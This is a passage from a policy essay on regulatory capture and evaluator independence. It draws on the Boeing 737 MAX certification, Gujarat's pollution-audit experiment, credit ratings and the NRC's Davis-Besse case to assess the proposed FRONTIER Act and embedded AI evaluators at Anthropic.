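On 29 October 2018, a faulty sensor on Lion Air flight 610 caused MCAS to push the nose down more than 20 times. The aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. Boeing and the FAA both issued advice to pilots within days, but neither document named MCAS. The FAA had mentioned it in a draft and then deleted the reference.

In December 2018 the FAA estimated that, without a fix, the MAX fleet could suffer 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime and kill more than 2,900 people. But it let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. If those 15 crashes were spread evenly over 30 years, there would be one every two years, and waiting six months for a fix would carry roughly a one-in-five chance of another crash. The fleet was still small, so the short-term risk may have been lower. The FAA said at the time that it lacked the data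 to justify grounding the aircraft.

On 10 March 2019, a faulty sensor activated MCAS on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, and all 157 people on board died. China, the European Union, Canada and others grounded the MAX before the FAA did on 13 March.

### What the investigators found

The FAA asked an international team of specialists from its own staff, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities to review how it had certified the 737 MAX's flight controls. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) found that the FAA could not have properly assessed Boeing's work on MCAS because it knew too little about the system and had "limited involvement" in overseeing it, according to AIN's *Review Panel Faults FAA, Boeing in Max Certification Report* (2019). The team also found too few FAA specialists on the project and "undue pressures" on some of the Boeing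 employees who acted for the agency, according to Insurance Journal.

However, the Joint Authorities Technical Review found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the rule for certifying modified aircraft. The rule let them leave unaffected parts of the old design alone, and did not require an analysis of how the changes might interact across the whole aircraft. The team's chair, Christopher Hart, warned that as systems become more complex, a product can comply with every regulation and still be unsafe. The team took no position on whether the FAA should keep the ODA system. It recommended examining whether the process could be less bureaucratic, so that engineers and officials could communicate more easily. This recommendation is in tension with the view that the solution to capture is more distance between regulator and firm.

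In February 2021 the Transportation Department's inspector general reached a similar conclusion in *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight*. Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process, but its weaknesses led to what the inspector general called a "significant misunderstanding" of MCAS. The FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of the system until after the first crash.

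The House committee's staff went further and blamed "regulatory capture". They pointed to a 2016 Boeing survey in which 39% of the authorised representatives who responded perceived undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. They also cited career FAA officials who had documented managers overruling the agency's specialists at Boeing's request, including in a dispute over lightning protection on another aircraft, the 787. In a draft survey of the FAA's safety staff in 2020, 43% of respondents thought the agency delegated too much to industry.

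### Reforms and another failure

Congress responded with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. Several of its provisions address failures in the MCAS case. Manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information to the FAA. The agency must approve new members of a manufacturer's delegated unit. Before it delegates findings on a critical design feature, it must also check assumptions about how pilots will behave. The act forbids a manufacturer's supervisors from interfering with the unit's work. According to the Senate Commerce Committee, Section 102 required a standard for safety management systems, which are formal procedures for finding and reducing hazards.

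The act also ordered a study by outside experts, who reported in February 2024. They found a "disconnect" between Boeing's senior managers and other employees on safety culture. Koenig (2024) reported for the Associated Press that employees who checked the company's aircraft questioned whether they could raise problems without fear of retaliation. Members of the delegated unit were among those who doubted Boeing's reporting systems (Patient Safety Learning, 2024). These doubts are serious because the new disclosure rules depend on employees' willingness to report bad news. The FAA accepted all 53 of the panel's recommendations, 44 of which were addressed to Boeing (FAA, *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations*, 2024).

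The panel was already at work when a door plug, a cover for an unused door opening, blew off an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 in flight on 5 January 2024, killing nobody. Investigators found that Boeing's workers had not reinstalled the bolts that hold the plug in place. The FAA had been issuing the airworthiness certificates for all new MAX aircraft itself since 2019, so taking that power away from Boeing had not prevented the failure. An FAA inspector making a final check could easily fail to notice that bolts behind the cabin wall were missing, but someone watching the assembly might have caught the problem.

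In August 2023, FAA officials had tried to return the authority to issue airworthiness certificates to Boeing. According to View from the Wing, the inspector general found that they had no objective criteria for doing so and had based the 787 decision on only three inspections. The door-plug failure stopped the plan. The FAA then limited production to 38 MAX aircraft a month, according to CAPA's *US FAA to allow limited delegation to Boeing for airworthiness certificates* (2025).

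The FAA was more careful the next time it delegated certification to Boeing. From 29 September 2025, Boeing and the FAA issued airworthiness certificates for some 737 MAX and 787 aircraft on alternating weeks. The FAA (2025) said this would free its inspectors to watch critical stages of assembly. On 20 July 2026, it let Boeing resume issuing the certificates for all new aircraft of both types. The FAA (2026) said it did so because eight months of data had shown similar production quality whether Boeing or the agency did the checking.

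Comparing the alternating weeks gave the FAA a much better basis for a decision than three inspections. But the comparison can't reveal faults that both sets of inspectors miss, and Boeing knew that the FAA was watching. It also doesn't show whether Boeing's employees would disclose a flaw in a new design. The decision does not let Boeing approve the MAX 7 or MAX 10 designs independently, as View from the Wing points out, but the FAA did renew Boeing's wider ODA for three years in 2025.

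### Capture, concealment or too few staff?

To prove that the FAA was captured, the House staff would need to show that Boeing repeatedly and intentionally moved the agency's decisions away from the public interest. The public interest is easier to define here than in most cases, since an airliner should not crash because one sensor fails. Boeing's intentions are also well documented. In March 2017 its chief technical pilot, Mark Forkner, wrote that the company would "go face to face with any regulator" who tried to require simulator training.

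Boeing's concealment explains the FAA's worst decisions before the first crash better than favouritism does. The officials who let Boeing remove MCAS from the manual did not know how powerful the system had become. In a 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS, although a jury later acquitted one of them, Mark Forkner, of fraud. Repeated concealment of this kind could count as information capture.

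Delegation made the concealment worse. Several of the authorised representatives who were supposed to act for the FAA knew about the slow pilot response or the sensor problem, but the agency itself did not. Their silence was often legal. The House committee documented four cases in which representatives failed to protect the FAA's interests, and acknowledged that not all of them broke the agency's rules or guidance.

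A shortage of FAA staff also contributed. More specialists might have asked what MCAS did at low speed or noticed that Boeing had redesigned it, but they would not necessarily have learned about a simulator test that Boeing kept to itself. Budget limits also do not fully explain the FAA's reliance on Boeing. In October 2018, a few weeks before the Lion Air crash, Congress told the FAA to make fuller use of delegation, a change manufacturers had sought. That law came too late to affect the certification of the MAX, but it could be evidence of capture in Congress.

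The strongest evidence of capture inside the FAA is that managers overruled their own specialists. The managers knew about the specialists' warnings, so neither concealment nor a lack of staff explains their decisions. However, a manager can have good technical reasons for overruling a specialist. Proving capture would require reviewing many disputes to see whether managers sided with Boeing more often than the evidence justified, and the House staff described only a few.

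The decision not to ground the MAX is harder to classify. By December 2018 the FAA knew about MCAS and had its own alarming forecast, so it could no longer blame ignorance of the system. It may have been protecting Boeing, or it may have relied too much on pilots to cope until the new software was ready. The FAA did not give Boeing everything it wanted. Boeing asked for the lightest level of pilot training on MCAS, printed material only, but the FAA warned on 1 March 2019 that Boeing's software changes might not qualify.

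Earlier enforcement was similarly mixed. By 2015 the FAA was pursuing 13 investigations of Boeing, which a thoroughly captured agency would have been unlikely to do. It then settled them for $12 million, with up to $24 million more if Boeing failed to improve. The House committee compared this with Boeing's gross profits of more than $80 billion over the years when most of the violations occurred. The full $36 million would have been less than 0.05% of those profits.

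The documents therefore support a narrower charge than the House staff made. Boeing repeatedly concealed information, and a thinly staffed FAA depended on people whose careers Boeing controlled. Some FAA managers may also have been captured, but the published evidence does not show how many agency decisions this affected.

### The defence of delegation

Regulators have long used delegation, and flying became very safe while they did. According to the Joint Authorities Technical Review, the world had averaged one fatal airliner crash for every 2.5 to 3 million flights over five years, and the United States had lost only one airline passenger in more than a decade. In his letter to the FAA, Hart credited the agency's certification process with a major role in this record. If the FAA was captured, it was probably weak capture, because the public was still much safer than it would have been with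 no certification.

The safety record does not show that the current form of delegation is the best one. Pilots, airlines, mechanics and air traffic controllers also deserve credit for that record, and much of the improvement came while the FAA still appointed designees individually. Boeing had held its ODA for only about three years when it applied to certify the MAX. The MAX was one failure among many successful projects, but critics would have struggled to find a concealed flaw in the others if it had not yet caused a crash.

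A stronger argument for delegation is that the FAA has too few engineers to check Boeing's work itself. The agency has roughly 400 certification engineers, while Boeing has 40,000 to 45,000 engineers, according to View from the Wing. Repeating even a tenth of the work of 40,000 engineers would take 4,000 people, ten times the FAA's present number, and the agency would probably have to recruit many of them from Boeing. Officials can examine the most dangerous parts of a design themselves, but only if they know which parts those are. Boeing avoided closer scrutiny of MCAS partly because neither the company nor the FAA classified the system as safety-critical.

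The FAA could keep delegation but change who controls the delegated employees. It could choose them itself, protect them from dismissal and require them to report any disagreement directly to an FAA official. Boeing would still pay their salaries, but they would not have to take problems to a Boeing manager. The 2020 act moved partway back towards this older arrangement.

### What would carry over to an AI licence

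An AI licensing authority would face the same temptation to delegate. If the imaginary developer Alder had hundreds of people who understood its new model and the authority had ten, officials might let some of Alder's employees certify its safeguards. Those employees would depend on Alder for their salaries and could also hold shares in it. A delay could also cost Alder more (about $1.1 billion in the earlier hypothetical application) than Boeing stood to lose under the Southwest contract ($400 million or less).

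Alder could also copy Boeing's methods fairly easily. It might describe an important new ability as a small improvement to an already licensed model, much as Boeing described MCAS as part of an older system. The FRONTIER Act's criteria for whether a modified model is substantially new would be an obvious target for this tactic. Alder might also give the model more powerful tools after officials have reviewed it. The authority could require a new review after any such change and make Alder's certifying employees send unfavourable test results directly to officials.

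Aviation has far better accident data than AI. Airliners make millions of flights, and investigators can recover flight recorders and wreckage after a crash. After the Lion Air crash, the FAA could estimate how many more crashes to expect, but then made the wrong decision. An AI authority could collect data on common failures, such as models that give dangerous instructions, but it would have almost no data for estimating the chance of a rare catastrophe.

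Aircraft also change slowly. A manufacturer needs approval to alter a certified design, and each new aircraft must match that design, so inspectors have a fixed standard to check against. Copies of an AI model are identical, so they mostly don't need individual certificates like the airworthiness certificate issued for each aircraft. But a developer can change the model's instructions, tools and safeguards every day after release, so certifying one version would provide little assurance about the next.

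The FAA can also give its representatives detailed standards to apply, yet Boeing's representatives still struggled to act independently. AI has few comparable standards, so an authority that delegated certification to Alder's employees would often leave them to decide how much risk was acceptable. The authority could use outside evaluators instead, but they would be less independent if Alder chose and paid them.

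## Evaluators paid by the developers they assess

Boeing could promote or dismiss the employees who certified its aircraft for the FAA, but a developer has no such power over an outside evaluator's staff. A developer that chooses and pays its evaluator can still hire a more lenient one next year, so evaluators have a reason to be lenient if they want to keep the contract or win it. Financial auditors and many food-safety inspectors have the same conflict of interest. An experiment measured how much harm this conflict did in the Indian state of Gujarat, and how much of that harm a regulator could undo.

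### The Gujarat experiment

A 1996 court order required Gujarat's more polluting plants to hire a private auditor every year. The auditor visited three times, measured air and water pollution, and reported to the state regulator. The regulator recertified auditors every two years and could strike them off for false reports, and an audit firm could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. Even so, regulators, auditors and plants all considered the reports unreliable, according to *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013). An audit could cost as little as $200, less than the measurements cost to take, so some auditors probably made them up.

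The researchers and the regulator tested a different arrangement on 473 plants, mostly textile factories, in 2009 and 2010. They randomly chose about half of the plants to follow new rules, which had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees (about $900), enough to cover proper measurements. Plants under the old rules reported paying 24,000 on average.
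- Engineers from independent colleges returned without warning to repeat a random 20% of the readings. Duflo and colleagues call these visits back-checks.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings matched the back-checks earned more. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

Near the end, the researchers back-checked a sample of plants under the old rules. For soot and dust from boiler chimneys, the auditors had reported that only 7% of these plants exceeded the legal limit, but the back-checks found that 59% did. Almost three-quarters of the auditors' readings were just below the limit. The back-checks did not show this cluster. They would have shown it if the cause had been regulatory capture, with officials setting the limit at a level the plants could barely meet. Across all pollutants, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely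 showed compliance.

The new rules reduced these false reports by about 80%. Some audit firms that worked under both sets of rules at once reported more pollution at the plants that had not hired them, so the improvement did not come merely from using more honest firms. Plants under the new rules also cut their pollution, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties, and the share of readings within the legal limit barely rose. A few extreme readings from plants under the old rules also increased the estimated reduction, which fell to 0.11 standard deviations when Duflo and colleagues capped the top 1% of readings.

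The experiment can't show which of the four changes mattered most, because the researchers introduced them as a package. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus had its own effect, but that comparison was not randomised. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depended on each other. A plant could bribe a well-paid auditor if nobody checked the readings, and an auditor facing back-checks would still benefit from a reputation for leniency if plants hired the auditors. Accurate reports also mattered because the regulator acted on violations. In the year before the experiment, it had cut off water or electricity to about a tenth of the plants.

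The old rules already included certification, limits on how long an auditor could keep a client, and the threat of disqualification. An AI law that relied only on these safeguards would resemble the system that failed.

### Credit ratings before 2008

Credit rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay. Investors used to pay for the ratings, but since the 1970s the companies and banks that issue bonds have mostly paid for them. In the years before 2008, banks that packaged mortgages into securities could ask several agencies for a preliminary opinion, then pay for the rating they liked. The US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission reported that 83% of the mortgage securities Moody's rated triple-A in 2006 were later downgraded.

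Bad forecasts of house prices explain part of this failure, but two studies cited by Duflo and colleagues suggest that payment mattered too. John Griffin and Dragon Tang compared two teams at the same agency and found that the team monitoring existing ratings was more accurate than the team that issued them, which was more business-oriented. The gap between the two teams' assessments predicted later downgrades. Günter Strobl and Han Xia compared an agency paid by issuers with one paid by investors. The two agencies' ratings of the same companies differed more when the issuer-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake.

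In 2010 the US Senate voted to have a board assign agencies to rate new securities of this kind, which would have taken the choice away from the banks. The final Dodd-Frank Act ordered a study of the idea instead, and issuers still choose their rating agencies. In 2013, Duflo and colleagues wrote that they knew of no enacted reform that had fundamentally changed outside auditors' incentives. Legislators who want a Gujarat-style system for AI may find it easier to include one at the start than to take the choice of evaluator away from developers later.

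### Auditors and verifiers in the FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act would create two kinds of outside evaluator. A "large" developer, with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years, would hire an auditor every year to check whether it had followed its own safety framework. The auditor would not need a licence. Neither company could have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's pay could not depend on its findings.

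The "very large" developers would also have to retain an independent verification organization (IVO), a private body licensed by the Commerce Department, to judge whether the framework was good enough. Under the text introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, an IVO would have to demonstrate its independence from the AI industry before receiving a licence. At least every six months, it would report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, which would make it harder for the developer to soften a finding before officials saw it. Each year the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programmes for Congress, would report on how many IVOs there were and how independent they seemed.

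However, the developer would choose its IVO and presumably pay it. The bill's rules for IVOs do not repeat the ban on pay that depends on findings, and leave the matter to Commerce's conflict-of-interest regulations. They also do not prevent a developer from replacing an IVO it considers too strict. A company seems unlikely to be fully independent of the AI industry if AI developers were its only customers.

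A lenient IVO would mainly risk losing its licence. The Under Secretary would have to revoke the licence if models the IVO had verified proved to have inadequate safeguards, unless the IVO had warned about the problem and the developer had failed to fix it. Suppose a developer pays an IVO $50 million a year and would leave if the IVO became strict. Suppose also that the licence is worth $500 million in future income. If leniency carries a 1% annual chance of losing the licence, its expected cost to the IVO is $5 million a year, much less than the fee. If officials rechecked a random fifth of the IVO's assessments and caught the leniency half the time, the chance would rise to 10% and the expected cost to $50 million, so leniency would no longer be profitable. The bill would let the Under Secretary order extra assessments to "reproduce or validate" an IVO's findings, but would not require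 random checks.

After a catastrophe, a victim could sue a licensed IVO only for death or serious physical injury, and would have to prove wilful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. Some protection may be necessary, since an evaluator could hardly buy insurance against a disaster that killed thousands of people. But these limits would remove one of the penalties that make other professionals careful.

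Fathom (2026), the non-profit that developed the IVO model, says that competing verifiers would be accountable for real-world outcomes. With so much immunity, that accountability would come almost entirely from the licence. Fathom says it takes no corporate donations, including from frontier laboratories, so developers do not appear to have paid for its support for the bill. It also wants the government to be able to make developers fix problems before a catastrophe is imminent. Under the bill as introduced, a developer would have to say how it was responding to an IVO's recommendations, but would not have to adopt them unless later regulations required it. Accurate reports might then achieve less than they did in Gujarat, where the regulator could close a plant.

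### State laws and the choice of evaluator

The FRONTIER Act might also override state rules on auditing. The original bill's preemption clause covers third-party auditing and verification, and the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan lists Illinois's SB 315 among the laws the clause was aimed at, along with California and New York statutes. Trahan's November revision would let states keep more protective laws, which might allow a state to assign evaluators itself.

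California legislators have proposed two other arrangements. SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would have let the state's attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI models. Developers could have used a certificate as a defence in lawsuits over injury or property damage. AB 1405 would have made auditors enrol in a state register before carrying out audits required by state law, and given the public a way to report their misconduct. Both bills would have let developers choose their evaluator. SB 813 would also have given them an extra reason to look for a lenient one, because a certificate would have helped them in court.

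The table compares the FRONTIER Act with Gujarat and with two arrangements that Anthropic began voluntarily in 2026.

| Arrangement | Who selects the evaluator? | Who pays? | Who licenses it? | Who can remove it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, old rules | The plant | The plant | State regulator | The plant, or the regulator for false reports |
| Gujarat, new rules | Researchers, at random | Central pool | State regulator | The regulator, but not the plant |
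| FRONTIER Act auditor | The developer | The developer | Nobody | The developer |
| FRONTIER Act IVO | The developer | Presumably the developer | Commerce Department | The developer, or Commerce by revoking the licence |
| Accenture at Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic | Nobody | Anthropic |
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic | METR's donors | Nobody | Anthropic |

### Embedded evaluators at Anthropic

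Embedded evaluators work inside a developer's offices with roughly the access of an employee. They can watch a model during training and question the people who build it, so they depend less on the documents a developer chooses to send. Amodei promised in September 2026 to admit embedded evaluators to Anthropic. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would give evaluators similar access, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*.

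Anthropic's first partner was the consulting company Accenture. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) said that each company expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this work. That figure is for planned joint investment and does not show Accenture's fee. Anthropic is paying for the work directly, although it told reporters that the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources. Accenture will also evaluate other developers, according to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*.

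On the day of the announcement, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, published a letter on what would make an embedded evaluator independent. They said that frontier developers should not own or govern the evaluator, do other significant business with it, or make its pay depend on its findings, The Straits Times reports. Accenture seems to fail the second condition. In December 2025 it had announced a partnership with Anthropic to bring Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to businesses, and planned to train about 30,000 of its employees to use it. With annual revenue of about $70 billion, Accenture could easily survive without an evaluation contract, but a damning public report on Claude could hurt its consulting business.

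The arrangement with METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, is more independent. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had started work and would publish its risk assessments. The six team members have company hardware, office space and internal tools, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. They cannot see customer data, privileged legal communications or, in most cases, the architecture of the models. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes. Anthropic can require redactions in a few categories agreed in advance, and METR can say publicly if it thinks the redactions go too far.

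These publication rights are better than letting the developer control what outsiders may say, but the team is very small. Jacob Krell, of the security company Suzu Labs, argued in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that six people would spend most of their time keeping up with the documents. Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks, but Krell pointed out that those examiners come in larger, rotating teams. A bank also can't send its examiners away, whereas no law prevents Anthropic from ending METR's access.

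### The dispute over METR

David Sacks and other critics say that METR is too close to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR replies that it takes no funding from AI companies or their executives, according to The Straits Times. If that is accurate, METR does not have the conflict of interest that Gujarat's auditors had, because Anthropic cannot reward a favourable report with a fee. But the reply does not fully answer the charge, because a ban on money from companies and executives could still allow donations from a company's investors or more junior employees, and would not cover friendships. METR has also previously acknowledged that OpenAI and Anthropic gave it free access to models and computing credits.

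Personal ties are common in such a small field, and not all of them are with Anthropic. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, used to work at OpenAI. Such ties could make an evaluator sympathetic to a developer, or could simply show that the evaluator hired people who understood the subject. The critics have not shown that METR softened a finding.

METR's published work offers some evidence of how it deals with Anthropic. Earlier in 2026, it reviewed part of an Anthropic report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 could cause a catastrophe by automating AI research. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists the private material it used, including five passages missing from the public report, a draft of Anthropic's internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR (2026) also published its original review and an appendix on the differences between the two versions.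 This makes it easier to see whether METR changed its mind under pressure, although outsiders still can't check the private evidence.

A better test would be to compare METR's findings on Anthropic's models with other evaluators' findings on the same models, then do the same for OpenAI's. Sacks would have a much stronger case if METR were consistently gentler than other evaluators only on Anthropic's models. The test requires several evaluators with similar access, which is a good reason for Anthropic to work with more than one. SecureBio, which also evaluates Anthropic's models, could provide part of the comparison.

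### A market with very few customers

Fathom expects competition between licensed verifiers to improve their methods. The conservative newsletter Amuse on X warns that there may be too few, leaving developers to wait months for an assessment. It proposes letting developers take evidence from one evaluator to another, on the theory that evaluators work harder if their clients can leave. But developers who can switch easily can also look for a more lenient evaluator, as the newsletter acknowledges.

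Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, and they competed mainly by being cheap and agreeable. The three agencies that dominated credit ratings failed too, so the number of evaluators probably matters less than who chooses them.

The small number of developers may be a bigger problem. An audit team in Gujarat could take up to 15 plants a year, so a team with a full load lost about 7% of its work if one client left. An IVO that served only one of three leading developers would lose all of its IVO income if that client left. A shortage of evaluators could help the IVO, because a developer that was legally required to have one could not easily dismiss it if only two existed. But both IVOs would know that the developer preferred the more lenient one.

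Having the government assign IVOs to developers would remove much of this pressure. The Commerce Department could charge the very large developers a fee, pay IVOs from the proceeds and decide which IVO assessed which developer. The FRONTIER Act already includes a fee to cover the cost of its register of developers, so a second one would be a modest addition. Under this arrangement, an IVO would lose nothing by being strict, unless it also sold other services to developers or its staff hoped to work for them. A captured department could still give the most lenient IVOs the most work, which is a reason to assign them at random.

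Representative Josh Gottheimer would have the government review the most advanced models itself, according to Amuse on X. Developers would no longer choose their reviewer, but the government would need to hire many more experts.

Back-checks would be harder to copy. In Gujarat, a second team could repeat a measurement with the same instruments in the same chimney. Two honest evaluators of an AI model might disagree about whether its safeguards are adequate, so a bonus for agreeing with the back-check could just teach them to give the expected answer. Officials could still repeat the parts of an assessment that produce clear results, such as tests of whether a model completes a hacking task. They could also give evaluators a test model with a hidden flaw and see whether the evaluators report it. Duflo and colleagues mention a similar idea from the economist David Rahman, in which a supervisor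 secretly changes something and checks whether the monitor notices.

An evaluator would need a standard for deciding what was safe enough, even if developers could neither choose nor dismiss the evaluator. The FRONTIER Act would let each IVO propose its own benchmarks and methods for the Under Secretary's approval. The minimum requirements for assessments would have to take account of existing "best practices", as would the developers' own frameworks.

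## Industry-written standards: the Nuclear Regulatory Commission

When a regulator judges companies by "best practices", the industry in effect drafts part of the rules. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, has worked this way openly for decades. Some critics say it favours the owners of nuclear plants, while others say it is so cautious that hardly anyone can build a new plant. Both could be right, because an established owner might want an agency lenient with old plants and slow to license new ones.

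### Splitting the Atomic Energy Commission

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 made the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) responsible for both developing a civilian nuclear industry and keeping it safe. The same five commissioners oversaw both, so officials who delayed a reactor on safety grounds also delayed their own agency's programme. Schaefer (2002) recalls that by the early 1970s critics were sharply attacking the AEC for this conflict. In public hearings that began in 1972, some of the government's own experts disputed the AEC's assumptions about emergency cooling systems. Congress abolished the agency in 1974. Its research and promotional work eventually went to the Department of Energy, and its regulatory work to the NRC, which opened in 1975.

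After the split, safety officials no longer worked for an agency whose success depended on how many reactors companies built. But the NRC took over the AEC's regulatory staff and rules, and it still got most of its information about reactors from their owners. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, a presidential commission chaired by John Kemeny concluded that some of the AEC's promotional outlook had survived in the new agency.

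The FRONTIER Act would create a milder version of the AEC's conflict. Its Under Secretary for AI Security would work in the Commerce Department, which exists largely to promote American business.

### From trade-association draft to regulatory standard

Many NRC rules state a general requirement and leave the engineering details to guidance. Much of that guidance comes from the Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), a trade association that also lobbies Congress. Its members include the companies that operate nuclear plants. A typical standard develops as follows:

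1. The NRC adopts a rule.
2. NEI brings together engineers from its member companies, who draft a guideline on how to comply.
3. NRC staff discuss the draft with NEI, usually at public meetings, and NEI revises it.
4. The NRC publishes a regulatory guide that accepts the guideline as one way to meet the rule, with any exceptions it thinks necessary.
5. Plant owners adopt the guideline, and NRC inspectors check their work against it.

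A regulatory guide is not binding, so an owner can propose another method. But the owner must then persuade NRC staff that the method is good enough, and most owners find it easier to use the one the agency has already accepted.

One of these guidelines, NEI 96-07, helps owners decide which changes they can make to a plant without asking the NRC first. Under a rule the NRC revised in 1999, an owner needs permission if a change would cause "more than a minimal increase" in, among other things, the consequences of an accident. NEI 96-07 treats an increase in the estimated radiation dose from an accident as minimal if it is no more than a tenth of the gap between the present estimate and the legal limit, and the dose stays within a separate NRC guideline. If the limit were 25 rem (a unit of radiation dose) and the present estimate were 5, the gap would be 20, so the owner could make a change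 that raised the estimate to 7 without permission, provided the NRC guideline allowed it. A later change could add a tenth of the remaining 18, under the same condition.

The NRC endorsed NEI 96-07 in November 2000 but warned that the document's worked examples might not apply to every plant. If an AI authority endorsed a guideline from the leading developers on which upgrades needed a new review, those developers would strongly influence how often officials examined their models.

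The NRC benefits a lot from this arrangement because NEI's engineers know how the plants work, their labour costs the government nothing, and companies are less likely to fight a standard they helped to write. In return, the agency lets NEI write the first draft. Staff who receive a finished document tend to argue about particular passages and may never ask whether a completely different method would be safer. Outside groups can comment, but often only after NEI and the staff have settled most of the details. Officials who seldom write standards may also get worse at judging them.

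The NRC also relies on technical codes from engineering societies such as the American Society of Mechanical Engineers. The committees that write those codes include manufacturers, insurers and NRC staff, so plant owners have less control over the result. An AI authority that lacked the expertise to write its own standards could rely on similar committees instead of a trade association.

Even a good industry guideline achieves little if nobody checks that companies follow it. The Electric Power Research Institute, a research consortium whose members include utilities, issued guidance on preventing corrosion from boric acid, a chemical that many reactors use in their cooling water. The NRC discontinued its procedure for inspecting companies' corrosion programmes because inspectors had rarely found time to use it. In *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), what is now the Government Accountability Office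 concluded that this left the NRC with no reliable way to know whether companies were controlling the corrosion.

### Fees and the budget threat of 1998

Since 1990 Congress has required the NRC to recover most of its budget from the companies it regulates. In fiscal year 2004, fees covered about $546 million of its $626 million budget. A plant owner has much less power over the NRC than a Gujarat factory had over its auditor, because the owner can't withhold the fee or choose another regulator. But Congress sets the NRC's budget, and the industry has a reason to lobby for a smaller agency because it pays for nearly every extra inspector.

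In 1998 Senator Pete Domenici, a strong supporter of nuclear power who chaired the subcommittee responsible for the NRC's budget, threatened to cut that budget by about a third. In his book *A Brighter Tomorrow*, he later described the threat as a way to make the agency less hostile to the industry. In 1999 the NRC closed the office that analysed operating experience at reactors to save money, and gave its work to other offices. The next year the agency adopted a new oversight system, which concentrated inspections on the equipment it considered most important and relied more on performance figures that the plants reported. It also made the "reduction of unnecessary regulatory burden" one of its performance goals.

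These changes weren't necessarily bad for safety. The NRC said that plants had become safer over 25 years of operation, and an inspector who spends less time on trivial violations may notice more serious ones. But the new system depended on the NRC knowing which parts of a plant were dangerous, and the agency had just closed the office meant to help identify them.

### The hole in the reactor at Davis-Besse

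A subsidiary of the power company FirstEnergy then owned Davis-Besse, a nuclear plant in Ohio. The plant's reactor core sits in a steel vessel full of hot, pressurised water, and metal tubes called nozzles pass through the vessel's lid. If a crack ran far enough around a nozzle, the pressure could blow the nozzle out and let the cooling water escape.

In spring 2001, inspectors found large cracks of this kind at the Oconee plant in South Carolina. That August, the NRC asked the owners of similar reactors to inspect their nozzles by 31 December or explain why it was safe to wait. FirstEnergy wanted to wait until Davis-Besse shut down for refuelling at the end of March. But all six other reactors from the same manufacturer had cracked, leaking nozzles, and a FirstEnergy manager agreed that Davis-Besse probably did too. The plant's operating rules did not allow any such leak.

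NRC staff compared FirstEnergy's plan with five safety principles from guidance on licence amendments, because the agency had no guidance on when to shut down a plant. In September they concluded that the plan met only one of the five, and later doubted that it met even that one. They drafted an order to shut the plant by the end of December and sent it to the commissioners on 21 November.

About a week later the NRC told FirstEnergy about the order and asked whether the company could do anything to avoid it. The next day FirstEnergy offered to bring the shutdown forward to 16 February, lower the reactor's operating temperature from 605 to 598 degrees Fahrenheit, and have an operator ready to start emergency cooling. One NRC official later dismissed the measures as "window dressing", but other staff thought the operator would make a real difference. The NRC accepted the offer within days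 and dropped the order. After approving the delay, it learned that the operator would have other duties.

The NRC also relied on a risk calculation. It put the yearly chance of a nozzle failure that let cooling water escape at 1 in 50, and used FirstEnergy's estimate of a 1 in 370 chance that such a failure would damage the core. Together, these give a chance of core damage of about 1 in 18,500 a year, or roughly 1 in 140,000 over the extra seven weeks. The yearly figure was above the limit in NRC guidance, which generally ruled out changes that added more than 1 in 100,000 a year. GAO's consultants thought the uncertainty was so large that the estimate had little value.

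In March 2002 workers removed about 900 pounds of boric acid from the reactor's lid and found a hole the size of a pineapple. Leaking acid had eaten through six inches of steel over several years. The remaining barrier was a stainless steel lining less than a third of an inch thick, which had begun to bulge and crack. If it had burst and the backup systems had failed, the core would probably have melted.

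That December the NRC's inspector general reported that a desire to reduce the cost to FirstEnergy had driven the delay "in large part". The NRC's chairman, Richard Meserve, rejected this finding on behalf of all the commissioners. In *Report on NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse*, Meserve (2003) argued that the staff had considered costs only after agreeing unanimously that the extra weeks posed no significant safety concern. He added that the cracks were within the range the staff had predicted, and that nobody at the NRC had known about the corrosion. GAO found nothing in the NRC's records to support or refute the inspector general's finding about cost, partly because the NRC had kept no record of the meeting where it made the decision. The NRC took a year to give FirstEnergy its reasons in writing.

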